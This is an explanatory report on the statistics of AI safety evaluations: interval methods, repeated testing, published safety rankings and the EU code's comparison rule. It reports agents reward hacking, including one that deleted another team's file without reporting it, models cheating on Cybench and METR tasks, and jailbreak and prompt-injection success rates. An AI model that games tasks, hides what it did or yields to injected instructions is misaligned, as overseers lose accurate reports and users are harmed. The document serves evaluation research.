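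METR also warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would require many more tasks, so the series provides little information about rare failures.

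METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Newsroom America also says the doubling time in the original plot was four months. That is close to the January figure for models since 2023, but METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months.

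### Checking the results too often

An evaluator who follows models over time will probably look at the results many times. Suppose two models are equally safe and the evaluator adds the same number of prompts every week, tests the difference at the 5% level and announces a finding the first time it is significant. The chance of a false alarm grows with each look:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
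|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If the evaluator never stops, a false alarm is certain eventually.

A *confidence sequence* prevents this. It gives a new interval after every result, and in at least 95% of repeated series, all of the intervals contain the true value. It is *anytime-valid*, meaning the evaluator can check the results as often as they like and stop at any point.

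For two models that answer the same prompts, one can build a confidence sequence from the discordant pairs, the prompts that only one model fails. Let θ be the share of these that the second model fails. If b prompts so far have tripped only the first model and c only the second, calculate for each possible θ

R(θ) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of x^c × (1 − x)^b dx / (θ^c × (1 − θ)^b)

The top of the fraction is the probability of the results averaged over all possible shares, and the bottom is their probability if the share is θ. When θ is the true share, R behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, starting at 1 and staying the same on average with each new result. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their stake by 20, a result called *Ville's inequality*. The confidence sequence therefore contains all values of θ for which R is below 20.

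In the example from the section on comparing two models, model C alone failed 10 prompts and model D alone failed 30. R(0.5) is about 32, so the evaluator can conclude that C is safer no matter how many times they looked. The interval for D's share of the discordant pairs is 51% to 91%, compared with 59% to 87% for an exact interval with a single planned look. If the same model fails in every discordant pair, the evaluator needs eight pairs to conclude that the other model is safer, instead of the six needed with a single planned look.

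The one-sided bound from a clean record needs no correction for repeated checks if the evaluator counts from the first trial and stops using the clean-record formula at the first failure. A model whose true failure rate is above the bound had less than a 5% chance of getting that far without a failure. If the evaluator restarts the count after a failure, the bound no longer holds, because a model that fails 1% of the time will eventually pass 300 trials in a row, after about 1,940 trials on average.

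### Small losses that add up

Suppose a developer compares each release with the one before it in a non-inferiority test, which checks that the risk hasn't grown by more than an agreed margin. With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, a failure rate of 2% could rise to 5% over six releases even though every release passed. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this *biocreep*.

A rise of the full 3 points is unlikely, because a release that is worse by exactly the margin passes only 5% of the time, but smaller losses pass more often. If the standard error of each difference is 0.1 points, a release that is 0.2 points worse passes about 91% of the time. The chance that six such releases in a row all pass is 58%, for a total rise of 1.2 points. With a standard error of 0.2 points, that chance is below 1%. Longer tests let more of these small losses through because they can more reliably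 show that a small loss is within the margin.

The solution is to compare every release with the same reference model as well as with its predecessor. If the sixth release has to be within 0.5 points of the original, the total loss can exceed 0.5 points only if that test gives a false result. A regulator could also set a fixed limit on the upper bound of the risk estimate, which doesn't require anyone to keep the original model running.

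### Trends in safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on about two years of government testing. The institute's red team looked for *universal jailbreaks*, general methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. The time it took to find one rose from minutes to several hours, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. The UK government says that every system tested could still be bypassed and that protection varied between companies.

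The direction of this trend is believable because the testers presumably gained experience over the period, which would have shortened their searches if the safeguards had stayed the same. But search times vary a lot by chance. Suppose one search takes 10 minutes and a later one takes six hours, 36 times as long. If the chance of success per minute is constant during a search, times for two equally strong systems will differ by a factor of 39 or more in 5% of comparisons, so a factor of 36 isn't quite significant at the 5% level. With five searches per system, the average times would need to differ by a factor of only 3.7 to be significant. Skilled testers' times probably vary less than the constant-chance assumption implies.

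### Safety scores that follow capability

Even when the failure rate really falls, safety work may have contributed little. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general capability and training compute across dozens of models, and found that many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

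If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, it is safer on that test, even when safety scores correlate highly with capability. But the correlation suggests that the score might have improved without any work on safety. To look for the effect of that work, an evaluator can predict each model's safety score from its capability and check whether newer models do better than predicted. *Safetywashing* points out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that measures nothing useful would also have one.

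Later evidence suggests that capability doesn't explain all safety scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, whereas the two scores should rise together if capability explained both. They didn't set out to measure capability, though, so their study is only an indirect test.

Greater capability can also make each failure more harmful. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Suppose a new model complies with 1% of requests for cyberattacks, down from 2% for its predecessor, but the chance that its help works is 50%, up from 10%. The share of requests that lead to a working attack then rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, even though the new model complies half as often.

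## How published safety rankings are made and misread

On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis, which tests models for buyers, launched public rankings of AI safety. Such comparisons used to be scarce. In 2024, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, looked for published results from 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks and found full, up-to-date results for only 17 of the 120 combinations. Sixteen of the models had none. The benchmarks ranged from 100 prompts to more than 58,000. A model that passes all 100 prompts in the smallest benchmark has an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate, which is a weak guarantee for requests that almost everyone would consider harmful.

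### Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks with private test items. One of them measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent passes the checks on a task but defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

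A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each scenario counts equally, however often customers would meet it, if at all. Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating, and Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at this. Efroni plants detectable loopholes in the tasks so that a program can tell when a model uses one.

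Gray Swan tested 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The tracker's front page shows no intervals, but Faisal reports one for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, roughly what 140 independent runs would give.

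Faisal also says that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant for each of the 25 scenarios, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios must have had more than five runs. But extra runs of the same scenarios add little to the effective sample size if a model tends to behave the same way each time.

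Even without intervals, the scores limit how uncertain each average can be. Treat the 25 scenarios as a sample of the tasks that agents could face. A model's average is least certain if it always cheats in some scenarios and never in the others. For an average score m, the standard error is then

√(m(1 − m)/24)

which is 9.9 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's can't be more than about 0.8 points, because its cheating rates in the 25 scenarios add up to only 20%. The table uses these worst cases to compare other models with Claude Opus 5.5. It treats the errors as independent, although shared scenarios would probably make the comparisons somewhat sharper.

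| Model | Cheating score | Gap from Claude Opus 5.5, in standard errors (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 1.4 |
| Worst open-weight model | 44.1% | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 5.9 |

After a Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs, a gap must exceed 3.65 standard errors to be significant. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore cheats less than the three models at the bottom of the table, even in the worst case. The published scores are too imprecise to rank it against the other three. Astra's lead over it would be only 1.96 standard errors even if Astra's score had no error. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data per model and per environment, so someone could run a paired comparison, which might show which model cheats less in more of the pairs.

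Gray Swan also holds public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, the simple formula would give Terra a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. That is far too small, because the attempts came from 4,508 people who learned as they went, and only 1,179 of them succeeded. A valid interval would have to group the attempts by person.

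### An index and a set of grades

Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations into one score. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score also counts how often a model answers harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get the best possible refusal rate. The score is a weighted average, with more weight on refusals.

Suppose a safety score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92.7. A model that refuses 94% and answers 95% scores 94.3 and ranks higher, although it complies with six times as many harmful requests. That may be the right trade for an office assistant, but a buyer who worries about misuse should look at the refusal rate for harmful requests by itself.

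The index also tests proprietary and open-weight models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis reaches proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers). It does this to simulate a motivated attacker, who would download an open model and leave the classifier out. But a company that runs an open model behind a good filter would face a lower risk than the index suggests. The comparison also can't show how much of a proprietary model's advantage comes from the model and how much from the filters around it.

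At launch, the main chart showed 26 of the 56 models in the index, so a model's rank on the chart may differ from its rank in the full index. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now because the right answer in those areas depends more on judgment or context.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark gives systems grades instead of ranks. In the first version, a system is "Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system built from small open models. A system with a lower rate is "Very Good", and one with a higher rate is "Fair" or "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a rate below 0.1%.

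Grades have the same problem as tiers. Suppose the reference system fails on 5% of prompts, so "Good" covers failure rates from 2.5% to 7.5%. If each system is tested on 12,000 separate prompts, systems with observed rates of 2.4% and 2.6% would get different grades, although those rates are only one standard error apart. Systems at 2.6% and 7.4% would both be graded "Good", although their rates are about 17 standard errors apart.

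A failure rate of 0.1% means 12 failures in 12,000 prompts. If MLCommons gave its top grade, "Excellent", to any system with fewer than 12 failures, a system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would get the grade 46% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.1%, a system could fail no more than six times.

### Ranking by the cost of an attack

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the tests, and FAR.AI found no general method of breaking them for less than an estimated $14,000.

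The results clearly separate the two models that held from the two that broke, at least for this team and these attacks. The costs differ by a factor of at least 47. FAR.AI puts the whole spread at over a hundredfold, so if the strongest model's figure is $14,000, the weaker of the two broken models cost less than $140 to break. The results don't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break, because both searches ended before either model broke and so give only a lower bound on each cost.

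Ordinary sampling intervals would add little to this ranking because it depends mostly on the red team's skill. A better team might break Fable 5 for $5,000. Repeating the search with several independent teams would give some idea of how much the costs vary.

### Where the rankings agree

The security company F5 publishes its own leaderboard and reported in August 2026 that Fable 5 had entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (F5, 2026). This agrees with FAR.AI's result from the month before. Both rankings measure resistance to attacks, so their agreement is good evidence about that resistance but little evidence about other risks.

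Gray Swan's December scores can't directly confirm either ranking, because they are for newer versions, such as Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7. Its own benchmarks do agree on the order of three recent models:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Each misuse score is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. If the three models were equally safe and the tests unrelated, all three tests would rank them in the same order only 1 time in 36. But the chemical and biological tests are closely related, so the matching order is weaker evidence of a real difference in safety than it looks.

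The order changes for *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, reports that two of Google's models did best. Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance of being compromised within 15 different attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon had a 2.5% chance. The Claude models were close behind, while Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance. Gray Swan would need about 45,000 independent trials per model to distinguish 2.3% from 2.5% at the 5% significance level, so Argon's lead over Carbon probably means nothing.

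A model can resist outside attackers and still behave dishonestly on a user's task. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's tests, but Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. Anyone compiling a single "safest model" ranking would have to decide how to weigh these two properties.

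The organisations behind the rankings aren't fully independent of one another or of the industry. Gray Swan supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis launched alongside its index, and Nvidia, which also develops models, worked with both. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

### What developers publish about each other and themselves

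In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. Both companies published their results that August, and OpenAI titled its report *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse because they cooperated more readily with simulated misuse.

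The choice of estimand can decide how models rank, as in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more and also made more mistakes. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 12 wrong, and another answers 95 and gets 35 wrong, the first has the lower error rate across all questions (12% versus 35%) but the higher error rate among the questions it answered (40% versus 37%).

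Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the exercise, so the results don't apply directly to the products that customers used. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as exact like-for-like comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and had better access to them. Each had also developed its tests while working on its own models, which could bias the results in either direction. Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is fairly credible because the company had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor.

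In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo finds that AI labs often report averages for their own models with no measure of uncertainty. When they do plot error bars, these usually extend one standard error on either side, often without a clear label, so readers have to guess what they mean. METR's chart of time horizons was the only report he came across that used 95% intervals. Researchers outside the labs don't do much better. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

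Anthropic labelled some of its recent error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that bars with this label could show either a standard error or a confidence interval. If "within problems" means that Anthropic resampled only repeated answers to the same problems, the bars are probably too short for conclusions about problems outside the set.

Clean or near-perfect records have other gaps besides the missing counts that Kaur found. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examines one such record, on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that accompanied the model's release, reported pass rates near 100% but no check for cheating. Kouremetis tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that cheating had inflated some models' pass rates by up to a factor of five. Inflated pass rates overstate a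 model's dangerous capabilities, which errs on the side of caution, but a report that counts only passes also misses the cheating, which is itself a safety failure.

### How readers take error bars

Even experts misread well-labelled error bars. For *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues recruited researchers who had published in leading psychology, neuroscience and medical journals. They asked participants to move two averages on a screen until the difference seemed just significant at the 5% level. Many of the 473 respondents didn't adequately distinguish 95% intervals from standard error bars. Respondents tended to place 95% intervals too far apart and standard error bars too close together.

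When two estimates have the same standard error, standard error bars that just touch give a p-value of about 0.16, compared with 0.006 for 95% intervals. A reader who treats touching bars as the borderline of significance will therefore miss real differences on charts with 95% intervals and see false ones on charts with standard error bars. Many respondents also overlooked whether the two averages came from the same people or from separate groups. In an AI test, the equivalent question is whether the models were given the same prompts or separate ones.

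Arawjo objects to standard-error bars because readers treat them as almost certain to contain the true value, when a bar of one standard error does so only about 68% of the time. He also describes experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which readers of bar charts with error bars tended to think that values inside the coloured bar were more likely than values above it. They also tended to treat every value within the error bar as possible and every value outside it as impossible. They judged more accurately from charts in which the colour fades gradually beyond the 95% interval. Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that marks the 95%, 99% and 99.9% intervals in progressively fainter colour.

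Readers can still misinterpret results when 95% intervals replace standard errors. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed some people 95% confidence intervals for an average and others 95% prediction intervals, which show how much individual outcomes vary. The people who saw confidence intervals underestimated that variation, overestimated the effect of a treatment, and were willing to pay more for it.

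Readers of safety rankings could easily mistake the confidence interval for an agent's average cheating rate for the range of its rates across scenarios. An agent with an average rate of 4.1% over 25 scenarios might cheat about 4% of the time in each of them, or every time in one and almost never in the rest. A customer can't tell which from the confidence interval, so a chart of the 25 separate rates would be more useful.

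*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a number and its source only slightly. Vague verbal warnings that the number could be higher or lower reduced it more. The paper reports a series of experiments, including one on the BBC News website, that used topics such as unemployment and migration. There is no obvious reason why a range around a model's failure rate would reduce trust much more, though developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less.

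### Misreadings in print

Some news reports misstate what a percentage measures. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios", but the figure is a share of runs. There were only 25 scenarios, so even one would be 4%. He also writes that attackers succeeded against Nemotron in "94.3% of 15 attempts", but 94.3% is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If the attacks were independent and equally effective, each would need only a 17% chance of success to produce that figure.

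Government figures can be misread in the same way. Kouremetis cites NIST as finding cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and compares this with his own finding that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The first figure is a share of all logs, and the second is a share of successful runs only. In his tests, models passed 41.5% of the time on average but passed honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 15.4% of all runs passed by cheating. That is about 50 times NIST's figure, rather than the 120 times suggested by comparing 37.1% with 0.3%. The gap is still very large, and part of it may come from differences in the models, tasks and definitions of cheating.

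Kouremetis also reports that telling models not to cheat made four of them cheat more. He ran each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three prompts once, for 1,518 runs in total. With one run per task, an increase for a single model can't be significant on an exact paired test unless at least six tasks change. Among 22 models, a few will probably appear to get worse by chance, so the four increases may be noise. The overall fall in cheating, from 33.0% to 8.5%, is much easier to believe because it is based on many more runs.

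A perfect score can easily lead to a claim of safety. In another of its reports, F5 took Claude Haiku 4.5's "perfect security score" as evidence that Anthropic's approach works for smaller models too, and then referred to "enterprise-grade security". The score is evidence that Haiku 4.5 resisted the attacks in F5's test, but attackers can use others. Without knowing the number and variety of the attacks tested, a buyer can't use the score to calculate an upper bound on risk.

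TechRadar was more careful in its report on the Gray Swan results. Its headline was *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a warning of worse behavior when more is at stake, but the subtitle was still "The end of reward hacking?" Reward hacking has not ended, because an agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% per run has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs.

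Statisticians and researchers make the opposite mistake when they assume that overlapping intervals rule out a significant difference. Hariri and colleagues, for example, advise never declaring a winner when intervals overlap. Arawjo gives the example of a chart on which GPT-5.5 seems to win clearly until he widens the bars to 95% intervals and they overlap. He treats the overlap as a reason to doubt the win, which is fair as a warning, though his footnotes acknowledge that the difference could still be significant.

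Rankings rarely include upper bounds, so readers have rarely had the chance to assume that a model with a lower upper bound on risk is safer. That could change as FAR.AI's leaderboard grows. If FAR.AI tests a fifth model with a smaller budget and stops at $5,000 without breaking it, a table sorted by dollar amount would put the new model below Fable 5, even though the new model might be much harder to break.

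Headlines also tend to turn one test into a verdict on a whole company or type of model. Faisal and InternetUA both say in their headlines that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cheat far less than their rivals'. The seven lowest cheating scores belong to those two companies, but the claim doesn't hold for every model, since Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes open models as "faring worst". That fits the prompt injection results, but the two worst cheating scores belonged to closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

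Some published differences between models are far too large to be chance. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Even with only 50 independent requests per side, the 95% intervals would be about 84% to 98% and 3% to 19%. But the result applies to one kind of attack, and because the 8% pools the American models, it doesn't show which of them was safest.

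Several of these sources also interpret their results well. FAR.AI wrote that it had found no general jailbreak for two models below a stated cost, and didn't call the models unbreakable. Faisal noted that the intervals were wide and that the models ranked differently on prompt injection, and told buyers that a low cheating score "is no safety certificate".

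## Choosing and regulating when intervals overlap

Buyers and regulators often have to decide before the data show which of two models is safer. A hospital may need a chatbot this month, or a regulator may have to respond to a release within weeks. Both need a rule for acting when the intervals overlap, and sensible rules can favour different models.

### Rules for an unresolved pair

Models A and B from the earlier example had 0 failures in 300 trials and 3 failures in 3,000, respectively. We assume that both faced the same test distribution and the same judge. L is the lower end of a model's 95% interval, and U is the upper end.

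A buyer who goes by the observed failure rates chooses A. This rule doesn't account for the number of trials, so a model tested only once, without failing, would also rank above B.

Under *interval dominance*, the buyer chooses a model only if its whole interval lies below the other's. The buyer chooses A if U_A < L_B and B if U_B < L_A. Neither is true here, so the rule doesn't select a model. The buyer will then probably keep the model they already use, so in practice the rule favours the current model whenever it doesn't select one.

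The *upper-bound rule* is to choose the model with the lowest upper bound. That model is B whether the bounds are one-sided (0.26% against 0.99%) or two-sided (0.29% against 1.22%).

The economist Charles Manski, whose work on partial identification came up earlier, has long favoured *minimax regret*. Regret is the extra risk a buyer takes on by choosing the wrong model. If the buyer chooses A, the worst case within the two intervals is that A's rate is 1.22% and B's is 0.02%, a regret of 1.20 percentage points. If the buyer chooses B, the worst case is 0.29% against 0%, a regret of 0.29 points. The buyer picks the model with the smaller worst case, which is B. In general, A wins if

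U_A − L_B < U_B − L_A, or equivalently U_A + L_A < U_B + L_B

so with two models the rule selects the interval with the lower midpoint. The true regret can exceed these figures, because two independent 95% intervals are both right only about 90% of the time. A buyer who can use both models can do slightly better by splitting the requests. With 20% of them going to A, the largest regret falls to 0.24 points.

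The *expected-risk rule* is to choose the model with the lowest average failure rate under a prior. For a beta prior with parameters a and b, the expected rate after k failures in n trials is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The uniform prior has a = b = 1, which gives expected rates of 1/302 for A and 4/3,002 for B, so B looks safer. Someone who has seen many good models might instead use a Beta(1, 1999) prior, which has a mean of 0.05% and counts for as much as 2,000 trials. The expected rates are then 1/2,300 for A and 4/5,000 for B, so A looks safer. This person would have expected one or two failures from B, which had three, whereas A's record is about what they expected. For priors with a = 1, the choice switches from B to A when the prior mean falls below one in 600.

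| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest observed rate | 0% | 0.10% | A |
| Interval dominance | 0% to 1.22% | 0.02% to 0.29% | None |
| Lowest upper bound (one-sided) | 0.99% | 0.26% | B |
| Smallest maximum regret | 1.20 points | 0.29 points | B |
| Lowest expected risk, uniform prior | 0.33% | 0.13% | B |
| Lowest expected risk, Beta(1, 1999) prior | 0.043% | 0.08% | A |

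### What each rule rewards

Judging models by their upper bounds puts the burden of proof on the developer. An untested model has an upper bound of 100%, and only testing can lower it. To bring A's upper bound below B's, A's developer needs about 860 more trials without a failure. If A's true failure rate is 0.05%, it has a 65% chance of completing those trials without one.

The expected-risk rule can reward developers for not testing. Under the Beta(1, 1999) prior, an untested model has an expected failure rate of 0.05%, which is lower than B's 0.08% after 3,000 trials. A developer that suspects its model's failure rate is above 0.05% therefore has an incentive not to test it. The uniform prior removes this incentive because it gives an untested model an expected failure rate of 50%, although that rate is unrealistic.

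However, the upper-bound rule can select a model that is probably worse. Suppose model J has no failures in 1,000 trials and model K has 20 in 10,000. K's upper bound is 0.29% and J's is 0.30%, so the rule selects K, although K almost certainly fails about 0.2% of the time and J may hardly ever fail. Under the uniform prior, J's expected failure rate is 0.10%, K's is 0.21%, and J has an 87% probability of being safer.

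If every failure does the same harm, choosing the model with the lowest expected failure rate also minimises expected harm, given the prior. The prior can include evidence that the upper bound leaves out, such as the record of the developer's previous model. This matters for new models, because buyers who looked only at upper bounds could choose a model with years of test data over a safer one just because it was newer.

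Minimax regret needs no prior, and it selects J over K, with a largest regret of 0.25 points against 0.31. But adding a barely tested third model can reverse this choice, which seems hard to justify. Suppose the third model had no failures in 72 trials and has an interval from 0% to 5%. Nobody would choose it on this evidence, but its true rate could be zero, which raises J's largest regret to 0.37 points. K's stays at 0.31, so the buyer should now switch from J to K.

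A regulator who depends on developers for test data has good reason to prefer upper bounds, since developers decide how much testing to do. A buyer choosing among models with long test records will probably do better with expected risk, as long as they write down the prior before seeing the results.

### Fixing the test first

One objection to upper bounds is that developers can lower them by using easy tests. Suppose a model fails on 3 of 3,000 easy prompts (0.1%) and 15 of 300 hard ones (5%). Its upper bound is 0.26% on the easy prompts and about 7.6% on the hard ones.

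The objection is correct, but it also applies to the other rules. The observed rate would be 0.1% on the easy test and 5% on the hard one, and the expected rates under a uniform prior would be 0.13% and 5.3%. Using upper bounds does add an incentive to choose easy tests, because the bounds fall as the number of trials grows, and a program can generate and grade thousands of easy prompts for less than a few hundred expert attacks would cost.

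The usual reply is that the regulator must first fix the test, including the test distribution, the judge, the model's settings and the number of trials. This fits ordinary practice in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk in the first stage, before estimating the risk.

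A standard test prevents a developer from choosing easy prompts, but the developer could still train on the prompts or test ten variants and report only the best. The regulator also needs fresh prompts and a record of every run. Current practice falls far short of this. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. While these differ, a lower upper bound from one developer is weak evidence that its model is safer than a rival's.

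### When another test is worth its cost

More testing helps a buyer choose only if some possible result would change the choice. Under the uniform prior, the buyer initially chooses B, although there is a 32% probability that A is safer. If A completed 400 more trials without a failure, its expected rate would fall to 1/702, or 0.14%, still above B's 0.13%. Even without a failure, A would need at least 449 more trials to change the decision, so a shorter test would waste money for this purpose.

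Now suppose the buyer runs 2,700 more trials on A, which brings its total to 3,000. If A fails j times in the new trials, its expected rate becomes (1 + j)/3,002, while B's stays at 4/3,002. The buyer should switch if j is 0, 1 or 2, and then gains (3 − j)/3,002. Under the uniform prior, the probabilities of these three results are 10.0%, 9.0% and 8.1%. The average gain is therefore

(3 × 0.100 + 2 × 0.090 + 1 × 0.081) / 3,002 = 0.019 percentage points

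or about 190 fewer failures per million requests. If each trial costs $1 and the buyer expects a million requests, the test is worth running if a failure costs more than about $14. With only 10,000 requests, a failure would have to cost more than about $1,400.

Knowing both true failure rates exactly would prevent about 280 failures per million requests on average, so no test could prevent more than that on average. The extra 2,700 trials provide about two-thirds of this benefit. Nearly all the uncertainty is about A, so testing B further would be much less useful.

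Waiting for results also has drawbacks, so if switching models later is easy, the buyer can start with B and keep testing A. But a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded its *weights*, the numbers that make it work, so it makes sense to do more testing before an open release.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU's code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

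The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026).

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains a rule for comparing two models. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a systemic risk if it meets three conditions relative to a "safe reference model":

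1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. There are no known differences, for example in capabilities or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

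Lower scores count as safer because these benchmarks measure capability. The copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is worded slightly differently and refers explicitly to general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The second condition therefore compares capabilities, not failure rates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. A less capable model with much weaker safeguards could meet the second condition, and only the third would rule it out.

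With this status, a developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report for the model, bring in independent external evaluators before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives the example of a developer that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

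The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" can be read in at least three ways. Suppose the reference model answers 80 of 200 questions correctly (40%) and the new model answers 86 of another 200 (43%). The 3-point gap is only 0.6 standard errors, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is 11 percentage points.

| Reading of the clause | Does the new model qualify? |
|---|---|
| The score may exceed the reference by a tiny amount, such as 0.5 points | No, it is 3 points higher |
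| The score may not be significantly higher | Yes |
| The upper bound on the increase must be below a small margin, such as 2 points | No, it is 11 points |

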